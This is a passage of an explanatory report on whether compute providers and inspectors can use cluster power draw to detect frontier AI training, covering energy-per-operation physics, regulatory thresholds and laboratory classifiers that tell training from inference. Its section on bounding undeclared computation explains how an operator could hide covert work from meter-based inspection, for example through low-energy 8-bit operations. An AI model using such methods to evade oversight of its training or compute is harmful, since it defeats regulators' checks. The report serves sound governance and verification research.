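# The limits of cluster power draw as evidence that a customer is training a frontier AI model

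## Why power draw is used as evidence of AI training

Power draw is the rate at which a machine uses electricity. Compute providers, which are mostly cloud companies, rent out computers for AI work. They measure power draw constantly because they pay for the electricity and have to remove the heat. Several proposals for regulating AI would also use these readings as evidence that a customer is training a frontier model, which is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time.

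Suppose a provider sees one customer's machines draw a fairly steady 30 megawatts (MW) for three months, and the customer hasn't said what the machines are doing. What can the provider infer from the power draw?

The customer's power draw certainly indicates a large computing workload. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, as an example of the sustained draw of a training run. Training BLOOM consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. The customer's machines draw 30 MW, two hundred times as much. But a popular chatbot could also use 30 MW to answer its users. Ansari lists climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling as other jobs that power readings alone cannot distinguish from AI training.

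### What the machines do

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that AI needs, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU). Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point in policy papers, though newer chips outperform it. A server, or node, holds several accelerators, and a cluster is many servers joined by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one job.

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a cluster uses energy. A cluster drawing 30 MW for 90 days uses about 65 gigawatt-hours. One that holds steady at 30 MW can use the same amount of energy as one that swings between 10 and 50 MW, so total energy is evidence of how much work the machines did, while how power varies over time may be evidence of what kind of work it was.

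The unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or addition. An H100 can perform close to 10^15 of these a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Real jobs run below that rate because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. The share of the peak rate that a job achieves is its utilisation. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at a utilisation of 34%. Those figures multiply to about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so about 38,000 chips would be enough for 10^26. Either way, the run needs tens of thousands of chips for about three months, which very few customers can rent.

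Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by repeating one cycle a great many times:

1. The chips run a batch of examples through the model and get its predictions (the forward pass).
2. They work back from the errors to find how each parameter should shift to reduce them (the backward pass), which takes roughly twice as much arithmetic.
3. Different chips have worked on different examples, so they exchange results over the network and combine them.
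4. Every chip applies the resulting small update to the parameters it holds, and the cycle starts again, often about once a second in a large run.

In the usual arrangement, no chip can begin the next cycle until the slowest has delivered its results. Chips use a lot of power when computing and less when waiting, and because they wait together, the whole cluster's draw can dip. A training run may therefore show a pulse at its iteration cadence, the rate at which it repeats the cycle. Idle chips waste money, so engineers try to overlap the exchange of results with the computing, and the pulse gets fainter the more they succeed.

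Inference means running a model with fixed parameters to produce outputs. A language model does this in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, much like a forward pass. It then generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The chip has to fetch parameters from memory again for each round of tokens, which tends to take longer than the arithmetic, so this stage usually draws less power. Requests arrive when users send them, and servers handling different requests don't need to synchronize.

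In the textbook case, a training run draws power in a steady, rhythmic pattern, while an inference service draws it unevenly, following its users' waking hours. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to stand out by combining tens of thousands of accelerators, fairly constant use of them, particular patterns of traffic between chips, and little traffic with the outside world. A power meter can roughly indicate how many accelerators are running and how constantly they are used. It gives at best a faint indication of the traffic between chips, and none of the traffic with the outside world.

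### Why anyone asks

Interest in power draw as evidence of AI training comes mostly from law. Some rules impose duties based on how much computation went into training a model, and these rules are hard to enforce if nobody outside the company can check that amount.

US Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with networking above 100 gigabits a second, and called for cloud companies to report foreign customers whose training runs exceeded the 10^26 threshold. In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the cloud provision by requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report their large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and it is not clear that the department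 ever finished the rule.

The European threshold is ten times lower. Under the EU AI Act, as Ansari described it in April 2026, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Its developer, not whoever rented out the chips, must then assess and mitigate risks and report serious incidents. Ansari objects that the European, American and British approaches all rely on what developers say about themselves, with no independent technical way to check the compute figure or find an undeclared run.

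The newest American duty on providers is based on processing performance. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips, in effect the renting of computing power across borders. BIS had earlier advised that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Now a supplier needs a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a restricted company access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The restricted companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed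 country.

The unit multiplies a chip's peak rate by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that twelve million units is about 750 H100s. With servers and cooling, that many chips would draw about a megawatt, so the 30 MW customer would be far over the limit if it has a Chinese parent.

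This limit applies to capacity, regardless of how long the chips run and, for the most part, what they run. However, the licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the requirement also applies when someone uses remote access to train models for companies in the listed countries. Operators already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may have to find out who their customers' customers are and how they use the capacity. A data-centre operator in Johor or São Paulo therefore has a practical reason, which it lacked a year earlier, to wonder what a tenant is using 30 MW for.

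Governments are seeking electricity figures too. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs they import that are subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The trade minister told Parliament on 1 December that "we do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Power figures might expose a mismatch between the chips a site imported and the chips it runs, but they would not give a count. Tom's Hardware called it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of accelerators at a site from its power consumption alone, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

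Verifying agreements between states is a more distant use of power draw, and a more demanding one because a state may put great effort into hiding a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives power meters a limited role. Each party declares what its chips computed, and inspectors re-run parts of the declared work to check what it was. The meters help show whether the data centre also did undeclared work. Even this limited role needs research that nobody has completed, including a way to predict how much power a given workload should draw on a given cluster.

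### The provider as intermediary

Heim and colleagues made the fullest case in 2024 for asking compute providers whether a customer is training a frontier model. They wrote with Executive Order 14110 in mind, but their argument still holds without it. A regulator cannot easily see what an AI company is doing, whereas the company that rents it chips already keeps records on it and can cut off its access. Governments require banks, which are in a similar position with their customers' money, to verify identities, keep records and flag suspicious transfers. Heim and colleagues would give compute providers comparable duties, but only for the few customers who rent at frontier scale.

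Two of the proposed checks are relevant here. Compute accounting means estimating how much computation a customer did, whatever it was for. Workload classification means judging what kind of work it was, such as training or inference.

Compute accounting can start from the provider's billing records, which show which chips the customer had and for how long. Customers can hardly falsify these records. Multiplying the chips' peak rate by the hours and by an assumed utilisation gives a compute budget, which is the upper limit for any single job and so shows whether a training run of a given size was possible. A customer with 500 accelerators for a week did not train a frontier model on them. A customer with 40,000 for three months could have, but could equally have trained dozens of small models or served a finished one to the public.

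The ceiling also applies to only one provider. A customer can train part of a model with one company and continue with another, staying under the threshold at each. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total, since a customer computing at frontier speed stands out even if it leaves before reaching the threshold.

The proposal uses power draw as a fallback to help estimate how hard the chips are working when the provider cannot see this directly, since a server draws considerably more power when running a job than when idle. Heim and colleagues caution that power does not rise in proportion to performance, so an estimate must be calibrated for the particular device. They also say that many of their cluster measurements give limited insight alone and more in combination. Ansari similarly rates power monitoring as deployable today for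 coarse detection, but says identifying AI work would require further engineering and other signals. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists workload classification as an unsolved problem.

### Where the meter sits

"The cluster drew 30 MW" can mean several different things, depending on where someone took the reading.

Accelerators have built-in power sensors that software on the server can read. Data that a chip or server reports about itself is called telemetry, and chip telemetry gives the most detailed view of power draw, chip by chip and at short intervals. But a customer who rents whole servers often controls the operating system, in which case the provider may see the chip readings only if the customer shares them. The server's power supplies also report their output to a small management computer on the circuit board, which usually only the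 provider can access. That reading includes the power used by the ordinary processors, memory and fans as well as the accelerators.

Server racks get their electricity through distribution units, many of which have meters. The building's operator owns these units, which need no software on the customer's machines and are hard for the customer to tamper with. A facility meter measures the supply to a whole hall or data centre, including cooling, lighting and every other tenant on the same connection. Some governments already receive readings at this level. Heim and colleagues note that EU rules require data centres with 500 kilowatts or more of installed computing capacity to report their energy performance, but a yearly total doesn't show how the power draw varied over time.

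A power meter placed farther from the customer's machines is harder for the customer to tamper with, but its readings are also harder to attribute to that customer. Attribution is especially hard in colocation, where the operator supplies the building, power and cooling while tenants bring their own machines, so the operator may be able to meter power only at the rack level. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted by The Straits Times, says that such operators may have limited visibility of who ultimately uses the computing.

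Power draw is appealing as evidence partly because most of the meters are already in place, and providers collect cluster-level consumption to maintain their equipment. A power reading also contains no code, training data or model parameters, which providers normally cannot inspect and customers would fight to protect. Heim and colleagues warn, however, that some fine-grained technical data could expose details of a customer's data, so the privacy is a matter of degree. Finally, computation takes electricity, so even a customer that misdescribes a job cannot run 20,000 accelerators at full power without an accurate meter registering the load.

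### Four claims

A provider looking at the 30 MW might want to assert any of these, and they are easy to run together:

1. The machines were running.
2. They used enough energy for a computation of a given size.
3. The work was training.
4. This customer trained a frontier model.

Power draw is a close to direct measure of whether a cluster is busy, if the meter covers the right machines and the observer knows their idle power draw.

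The second estimate requires assumptions about chip type and utilisation, and it is also an upper limit. If the customer has H100s, 30 MW for three months probably allows for a computation between the European and old American compute thresholds. Different chips or a different utilisation could change this estimate a lot.

The third claim concerns the kind of computation rather than the amount, so the energy total can't provide evidence for it. Any evidence has to come from how the power draw varies over time or from something other than power. The second and third claims are also independent. A cluster can use ample energy for a frontier training run while serving a chatbot, and it can spend three months only on training without any one of its models coming near the frontier.

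The fourth claim includes both and adds three conditions. Most of the energy must have gone into one model. That model must be among the most capable of its time, and the amount of computation only loosely predicts capability. The customer must also be the one doing the training, but the name on the contract may belong to a reseller with clients of its own.

Which of these claims a provider has to establish depends on who is asking. The 12-million-unit trigger in the BIS rule doesn't require even the first claim, because it counts the capacity a customer can reach, whether or not the chips are switched on. A regulator applying the EU presumption has to establish both the second and third claims for the same model, and then find out whose model it is.

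## From energy used to computation done

A provider can try to work backwards from the electricity a customer used to the amount of computation it did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple equation:

P = rF + P₀

P is the power draw in watts, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy per operation in joules. P₀ is the overhead, the power a machine draws even when it does no arithmetic, because of fans, idle memory and current leaking through transistors. The total energy used over a period is r times the number of operations, plus the overhead energy.

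A meter measures only P, and the same reading can correspond to different rates of computation. Suppose a chip draws 300 W. If the overhead is 60 W and each operation takes 1.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), the chip is doing 200 trillion operations a second. If each operation takes 2.4 picojoules instead, it is doing 100 trillion. An overhead of 100 W with 2 picojoules per operation also gives 100 trillion. Measuring for longer doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because r and P₀ can change whenever the job does. The provider needs information about them from another source.

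### How much the energy per operation varies

A chip uses energy when its transistors switch. The energy per operation depends on how many transistors have to switch and rises with the square of the supply voltage. At a fixed voltage, a chip running twice as fast draws twice the power for arithmetic and does twice as many operations per second, so the energy per operation stays the same. But faster clocks usually need a higher voltage, which raises the energy per operation.

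Kimpson and colleagues measured r on an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100. They had the chip multiply 2,048-by-2,048 matrices, which takes about 17 billion operations per multiplication, and read the energy used from a counter on the chip. They did this for 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location.

The number format had by far the largest effect on energy per operation. A chip can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter numbers need less circuitry. With everything else held fixed, the format that used the most energy per operation used 13.5 times as much as the one that used the least. The data values changed the energy by a factor of 1.88, because much of the energy goes into flipping bits. Multiplying zeros flips very few bits, whereas a checkerboard of opposite bit patterns flips every bit of the input at each step. Whether the data sat in the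 chip's cache or its main memory changed the energy by only 4%. Kimpson and colleagues expect a larger effect in jobs that spend more of their time fetching data, as text generation tends to.

The energy per operation ranged 25-fold, from 0.786 picojoules for 8-bit multiplication of zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit multiplication of the most energy-intensive data. Within 16-bit arithmetic, the usual choice for training, it ranged only from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. So a provider that knows the number format has removed most of the uncertainty about r. The remaining range may also overstate the problem for an honest customer, since its low end comes from multiplication by zeros, which does no useful work. Multiplying the values that Kimpson and colleagues chose to imitate real data took nearly as much energy as multiplying the checkerboard.

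These figures don't include the effect of voltage, which Kimpson and colleagues could not measure because the computing centre didn't let them fix the chip's clock speed. They estimate from the physics that voltage could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5.

The chip's overhead ranged from 63 W, before any software had loaded, to 96 W just after a heavy job. An A100 can draw 400 W, so this 33 W uncertainty is serious only when the chip is mostly idle.

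Kimpson and colleagues kept their chip multiplying continuously, which rarely happens in real jobs. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) show how much this can matter in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*. They trained the same image classifier twice on the same server of eight H100s, going through the same pictures 200 times in each run. The runs differed only in batch size, the number of pictures the server processed before each update to the model. With 512 pictures per batch, training took nearly 27 hours and used 123 kilowatt-hours. With 4,096, it took just over 5 hours and used 30 kilowatt-hours.

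The two runs did essentially the same amount of arithmetic, but the slow one used four times the energy. Its chips were busy only 36% of the time, against 77% in the fast run. The server draws 1.86 kW even when idle, which adds up to about 50 kilowatt-hours over the slow run and 10 over the fast one. Anyone who converted energy into operations at a fixed rate would estimate that the slow run did four times as much computation.

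### Working the 30 MW example

To apply this to the customer drawing 30 MW, the provider needs to know how much power one accelerator draws, including its share of the power used by the rest of the server. Latif and colleagues also measured this at Brookhaven National Laboratory, using the meters in the server's rack. Nvidia rates the server at 10.2 kW, but the most they could make it draw was about 8.4 kW, in a stress test that ran all its chips and processors at once. The server drew a median of 7.9 kW while training a language model with 13 billion parameters.

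A draw of 8.4 kW for eight chips is 1.05 kW per chip, and the accelerators account for about two thirds of it. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that an H100 draws a mean peak of 696 W under a stress test and 72.5 W when idle. At that rate, eight idle H100s would draw less than 0.6 kW, but the idle server at Brookhaven drew 1.86 kW. Most of the idle server's power therefore goes to other components, and a provider that reads only the chips' own sensors will miss it.

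These measurements are of one server, but larger jobs seem to draw similar power per server. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) analysed a benchmark run that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, on 64 servers. The run averaged 7.67 kW per server, including each server's share of the network equipment.

The calculation then goes as follows:

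1. 30,000 kW divided by 1.05 kW per chip gives about 28,600 H100s.
2. Each has a peak rate of 989 × 10^12 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and 90 days is 7.8 million seconds.
3. Multiplying these together gives about 2.2 × 10^26 operations at full rate.
4. At 30 to 50% utilisation, that becomes 0.66 to 1.1 × 10^26.

The former US threshold of 10^26 operations falls inside this range. The customer could have passed it only if its engineers achieved a utilisation above 46%. At the 34% that Heim and colleagues assumed, the customer would have performed about 0.75 × 10^26 operations.

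A power reading barely narrows down the utilisation. Newkirk and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the average power of an H100 server from the number of operations it does in each training cycle. Its average error was 11.4%, compared with 27 to 37% for assuming the rated power. But the provider has to work backwards, from power to operations. The predicted power rises with the logarithm of the work and levels off towards a ceiling. Near full load, a tenfold increase in the work per cycle raises it by only about 1%, so an 11% error in the power corresponds to a huge range of possible computation.

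The estimate also depends on what kind of machines they are and what they were doing. The table shows how much computation would be possible with the same 30 MW and 90 days under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Operations at full rate | At 30 to 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| H100s, 16-bit training only | 2.2 × 10^26 | 0.66 to 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Half the energy goes to inference | 1.1 × 10^26 | 0.33 to 0.55 × 10^26 |
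| 8-bit arithmetic at twice the peak rate | 4.4 × 10^26 | 1.3 to 2.2 × 10^26 |
| A100s, 16-bit | 1.2 × 10^26 | 0.36 to 0.61 × 10^26 |
| B200s, 16-bit | 3.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 to 1.7 × 10^26 |
| H100s, with the reading taken at a facility meter | 1.8 × 10^26 | 0.55 to 0.92 × 10^26 |

If the customer spends half the energy on inference, its training falls below 10^26 at any realistic utilisation.

Switching to 8-bit arithmetic has the opposite effect on the estimate. The A100's published peak is 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit and 624 trillion in 8-bit, and the table assumes the same doubling for the H100. Doubling may be too generous, because Kimpson and colleagues got 247 trillion operations a second in 16-bit and 308 trillion in 8-bit on their own A100, a gain of only 25%.

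*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the peak rates and rated power used in the rows for the A100 and the B200. An A100 does 312 trillion operations a second for 400 W, an H100 about 990 trillion for 700 W, and a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, about 2,250 trillion for 1,000 W. The table assumes that the rest of the server adds 50% to the chip's power, as it did for the H100. The same electricity therefore allows nearly three times as much computation on B200s as on A100s, and a regulator looking at a building's electricity bill may not know which chips are inside.

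Rated power is also an unreliable guide for Blackwell chips. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) ran several image models on servers with eight B200s or eight B300s, a later version rated at 1,100 W. The chips drew from 36% to 97% of their rated power, depending on the model. With one model, the B200 processed 8.8 images per joule and the B300 only 2.9, although both used the same number format. Zand and colleagues attribute the low draw to the chip sitting idle between many small pieces of work. They could not establish whether the cause was slow dispatch of the work or immature software for the new chip.

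Large matrix multiplications kept both chips busy. The model that relied on them most, an image transformer, drew 92 to 97% of the rated power in both training and inference. Large language models are also transformers and consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so the image transformer may be the better guide to a frontier run. But being a transformer doesn't guarantee that a model will run well on both chips. One that Zand and colleagues trained for weather forecasting ran eight times slower on the B300 than on the B200.

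The last row of the table assumes that the 30 MW reading comes from a facility meter, which also counts cooling and losses in the power supply. If these add 20% to what the servers use, the servers draw only 25 MW, enough for about 23,800 H100s, and the whole estimate falls below 10^26. An ordinary mistake about what the meter covers can therefore change whether the customer appears to be above the threshold.

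These choices matter much less for the European threshold of 10^25. Every estimate in the table is at least three times that threshold, so the customer had enough energy to reach it in every case.

### How the European Commission counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a very similar calculation. They are for the model's developer, which EU law calls the "provider" of the model. The developer can estimate its training compute from the model's design or from the hardware it used. The hardware-based formula is

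C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak rate of each chip and U the average utilisation. In one of the examples, a language model took 370,000 hours of H100 time. With a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the European Commission arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

The formula for computation doesn't include power. A compute provider's billing records already give it every term except utilisation, U, which the developer can work out from its own logs. Power draw could replace those logs only if it tracked utilisation closely, and Newkirk and colleagues' formula suggests that it doesn't near full load.

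The Commission wants estimates to be accurate to within 30%. A provider comes close to that standard if it knows that the customer trained the whole time on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, at a utilisation between 30 and 50%. Its middle estimate is 0.88 × 10^26 FLOP, and the ends of the range are 25% away. But this assumes that all the energy went to training. If half went to something else, the estimate is twice the true figure.

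Some operations also use electricity but do not count in law. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and compute them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that its developer declares as 10^25 operations when the chips executed 1.5 × 10^25. The Commission's guidelines do not require developers to count this recomputation, but it uses electricity like any other arithmetic.

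Developers can also leave out the computation for testing a finished model, for exploratory research and for failed experiments with synthetic data. But they must count the computation for generating the synthetic data they train on, unless that data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. Generating text is inference, so some of the customer's inference may belong in the legal total for training. Even a perfect method of separating training from inference would not produce the figure the law requires.

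Finally, the Commission counts all operations equally towards the threshold, whatever their number format. A customer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore do more counted operations with the same electricity.

### How much computation a reading leaves room for

The difficulties described so far arise even when the customer is honest. Kimpson and colleagues consider an operator who wants to mislead an inspector checking its declared work, as in the agreements that Baker and colleagues discuss. The inspector trusts the power meter, but the operator controls everything else, including the number format, the data and the clock speed.

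Their measure, β, is the largest amount of undeclared computation that can't be ruled out from the energy reading, as a fraction of what the machine could do at full rate in the declared number format. If β is 0.1, the machine might have done undeclared work equal to a tenth of its capacity, and the inspector couldn't tell from the energy total.

Energy is one limit on the extra work. An honest operator's declared work might have been expensive, at the top of the range for r, so the inspector has to accept a reading that high. If the work was really at the bottom of the range, the difference in energy is available for something else. Time is the other limit, since a chip can't do extra work while it is occupied with the declared work. Writing h for the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up, the two limits are:

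- Energy: h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_extra + b
- Time: (1 − h) × γ

Here r_extra is the energy per operation of the undeclared work, b allows for uncertainty about overhead, and γ is the peak rate of the undeclared work's number format divided by the peak rate of the declared work's. β is the smaller of the two limits.

On the A100, r_high and r_low are 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules if the declared work is in 16-bit. The lowest-energy 8-bit operation that Kimpson and colleagues could add to a running job used 0.51 picojoules. b comes to 0.26, and γ is 2. The energy limit is then 2.14h + 0.26, which rises as the operator declares more work, because more declared work can hide more undeclared work. The time limit is 2(1 − h), which falls as h rises. Both limits equal 1.16 at h = 0.42.

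A β of 1.16 means that the reading can't rule out extra work equal to 1.16 times the machine's entire 16-bit capacity. The extra work can exceed that capacity because 8-bit operations are faster. The figure is pessimistic because it assumes that every uncertain quantity favors the operator at once, which may not be possible on a real chip. On real hardware, Kimpson and colleagues ran extra work equal to 0.41 of capacity without the inspector's test detecting it. The true worst case therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

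The bound falls as the inspector learns more or assumes more. Each of these steps keeps the conditions of the one before:

1. β is at most 1.16 if the meter is accurate and the inspector has confirmed by other means that the declared work really ran, and ran in 16-bit.
2. It falls to 0.34 if the inspector can run the declared work again on its own hardware and measure the energy it takes. The inspector must also know the clock speed of the operator's chips, and the two sets of hardware must agree to within about 0.05 picojoules per operation.
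3. It falls to 0.071 if any undeclared work resembles one of two 8-bit language-model computations that Kimpson and colleagues measured. These took at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, five times as much as multiplying zeros.
4. It falls to 0.059 if the chip was also loaded and working throughout, which rules out the lowest overhead.

Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of establishing the clock speed is ready for use, and that without one, rerunning the declared work leaves β at about 1. So the last three figures describe what an inspector might achieve one day. The inspector also cannot observe whether the cheater meets the condition about the kind of undeclared work, and has to assume it. A milder assumption may be more realistic. Kimpson and colleagues think that someone secretly training a frontier model would need 16-bit arithmetic, and if the inspector assumes this, the 1.16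 falls to 0.66 and the 0.34 to 0.23.

These results all come from single A100s. Three other A100s gave the same energy figures to within 2 or 3%, but Kimpson and colleagues didn't test other models of chip. They also read the energy from the chip's own counter, whereas an inspector would use a meter on the supply cable. The meter's readings would include cooling and conversion losses, which would add to the uncertainty about overhead. They have no version of the bound for a whole data centre, where the operator can choose how to spread the declared work over thousands of chips.

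The 30 MW customer's H100s could do 2.2 × 10^26 operations at full rate. If the A100 fractions carried over to them, which nobody has shown, they would do 7.5 × 10^25 operations at 0.34 of that rate and 1.3 × 10^25 at 0.059. Even the lower total exceeds the European threshold, so a cluster this big needs only a small fraction of its capacity for a regulated training run.

An ordinary cloud provider is in a worse position than this inspector. Its customer usually hasn't declared any workloads, so the provider has nothing to rerun and no confirmed work to subtract from the total.

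### Ruling out a large run

Energy data is more useful for ruling out a large training run than for confirming one. A computation of a given size needs a minimum amount of energy on any given chip, but a customer can use any amount of energy without training a model.

At Brookhaven, Latif and colleagues measured a server drawing 7.97 kW during a stress test of the accelerators alone, which only multiplies matrices to generate load, and 7.92 kW while training a language model. An hour of either uses almost the same total energy.

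Even the number of operations has no firm lower limit. About two thirds of the customer's electricity reaches the accelerators. With the A100 energy figures, that would be enough for about 2 × 10^26 of the least energy-intensive 8-bit operations, but only 0.8 × 10^25 of the most energy-intensive 32-bit ones. A physical simulation in 32-bit arithmetic could thus use the entire 30 MW without performing enough operations to reach the European threshold.

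The provider can also work out the minimum energy that a given amount of computation needs. On H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, 10^26 operations take at least 29 gigawatt-hours, even if every chip runs at its peak rate the whole time. If the provider doesn't know the chips or the number format, it should assume the most efficient combination. For B200s in 8-bit arithmetic, again assuming that the peak rate doubles, the minimum is about 9 gigawatt-hours, or an average of 4.3 MW over 90 days. For 10^25 operations over the same period, the minimum average is 430 kW.

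A customer that stayed below these levels almost certainly didn't do a run of that size on the metered machines in those 90 days. The estimate leaves some margin, because a real run at 50% utilisation would take roughly twice the energy. That margin would shrink if the customer computed in 4-bit formats, which Blackwell chips support, or ran its chips at a lower voltage, which reduces the energy per operation. The minimum has to be recalculated for each new generation of chips, or some customers will be wrongly cleared.

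A customer drawing less than 4 MW generally hasn't rented enough chips for a frontier run, which the provider could already learn from its billing records. Power draw adds information when a customer has rented plenty of chips but hardly uses them. Suppose a customer rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days. At full rate, the chips could perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations, so billing records can't rule out a run of 10^26 operations. The chips would draw about 42 MW at full load, but the provider measures an average of only 12 MW.

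Going by the Brookhaven server, 40,000 idle H100s would draw about 9.3 MW with their servers. That leaves 2.7 MW for computation, compared with nearly 33 MW at full load. If power rises in proportion to computation, the chips did about 8% of what they could have done, or 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Heim and colleagues warned that the relationship isn't exactly proportional. But even if the estimate is too low by a factor of three, the provider could conclude that the customer stayed below 10^26 operations, though not that it stayed below 10^25.

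If the provider left out the overhead and treated all 12 MW as useful work, its estimate would be more than three times too high.

Once the chips are busy, the provider can no longer use energy to rule out a large run. If the same 40,000 H100s drew 42 MW, the power reading would not lower the ceiling on computation that the provider already had from the billing records. Unless the provider can independently confirm how much other work the customer did, it cannot rule out a training run of more than 10^26 operations.

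## Laboratory tests that tell training from inference

Unlike total energy, moment-to-moment changes in a cluster's power draw might show what kind of work it did, because each training cycle includes steps that inference lacks. In 2026, three laboratory studies tested whether software could recognise training from these changes. All three reported success rates above 95% for single chips or single servers.

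Researchers were identifying computing jobs from power draw before the current interest in AI rules. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) and *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures* (Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, 2021) identified known scientific programs on ordinary processors from power draw alone, with scores of up to 97% and 98% respectively. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sorted supercomputer jobs by type of neural network with up to 93% accuracy, and *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022) raised that to over 95%. But all the jobs in the challenge were training runs, so these accuracies don't measure how well training can be separated from inference. Power was also only one of seven chip readings in the data.

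### Why the two can differ on one chip

Either the speed of arithmetic or the speed of fetching numbers from memory can limit how fast a chip works. When arithmetic is the limit, the chip's circuits switch almost constantly and it draws a lot of power. It usually draws less when memory is the limit, because the arithmetic units sit idle much of the time.

Whether arithmetic or memory limits a chip's speed depends on how much arithmetic the chip does with each number it fetches. In the forward pass, a chip that processes 512 tokens together can fetch a parameter once and use it 512 times. The backward pass also works on large blocks of data, so both passes keep the arithmetic units busy. To update the parameters at the end of the cycle, the chip fetches each parameter and its correction, does a few operations on them, and writes the result back. Memory limits this step, so the power dips briefly.

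Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded this dip on an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. Fluctuations in the supply current stayed about equally strong through the forward and backward passes, then weakened sharply during the update. In runs that mixed short updates with long stretches of inference, the drop was typically about two thirds.

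Inference has no backward pass or weight update. Prompt reading resembles the forward pass in training, so arithmetic limits its speed, while memory limits text generation. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes the result as a short period of high power during prompt reading, followed by a longer period of lower power during generation. In *AIMeter* (2025), the power draw of an Nvidia A800 running a language model with 7 billion parameters peaked nearly 90 W higher during prompt reading than during generation.

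The difference in power can be smaller than the difference in arithmetic would suggest. *HAWK* (2026) reports that a chip made little use of its arithmetic units during generation, even when handling 32 requests together. But the whole board's power draw didn't closely follow how efficiently the chip was computing.

On physical grounds, training should be fairly easy to tell from text generation and much harder to tell from prompt reading. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) looked for overlap on an H100 by comparing how much arithmetic the chip did per byte fetched from memory in training and in 286 non-training set-ups. In 101 of those set-ups, the figure fell within the range for training, and prompt reading in 32-bit arithmetic matched training almost exactly. They deliberately picked difficult cases, so these numbers don't show how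 often ordinary inference resembles training. But the overlap means that a detector needs more than the average intensity of the work, such as how the readings change over time.

Rahman and Tajdari also argue that nobody can train a model without using energy on the backward pass. This pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as running the model on them. The provider can use this ratio only if it knows how many tokens the customer's machines processed, which a power meter doesn't measure. A chatbot that processes three times as many tokens as a training run could use the same energy in the same time.

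### Nine signals from the chip

For their main experiment, Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop GPU to the B200. They read nine built-in counters once a second: power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, the amount of memory in use, how busy the chip and its memory were, and the data traffic in each direction between the chip and the rest of the server.

Of these jobs, 867 were training runs, on models ranging from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters. Another 352 were inference, mostly with language models. The remaining 185 included scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idling.

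Rahman and Tajdari cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power, how much it varied, and how closely it matched the power a few seconds earlier. They classified the windows with a random forest, a set of decision trees that are each fitted to a random part of the data and whose predictions are combined by majority vote. They split the runs into five groups, and for each group they fitted the forest to the other four and tested it on the one left out.

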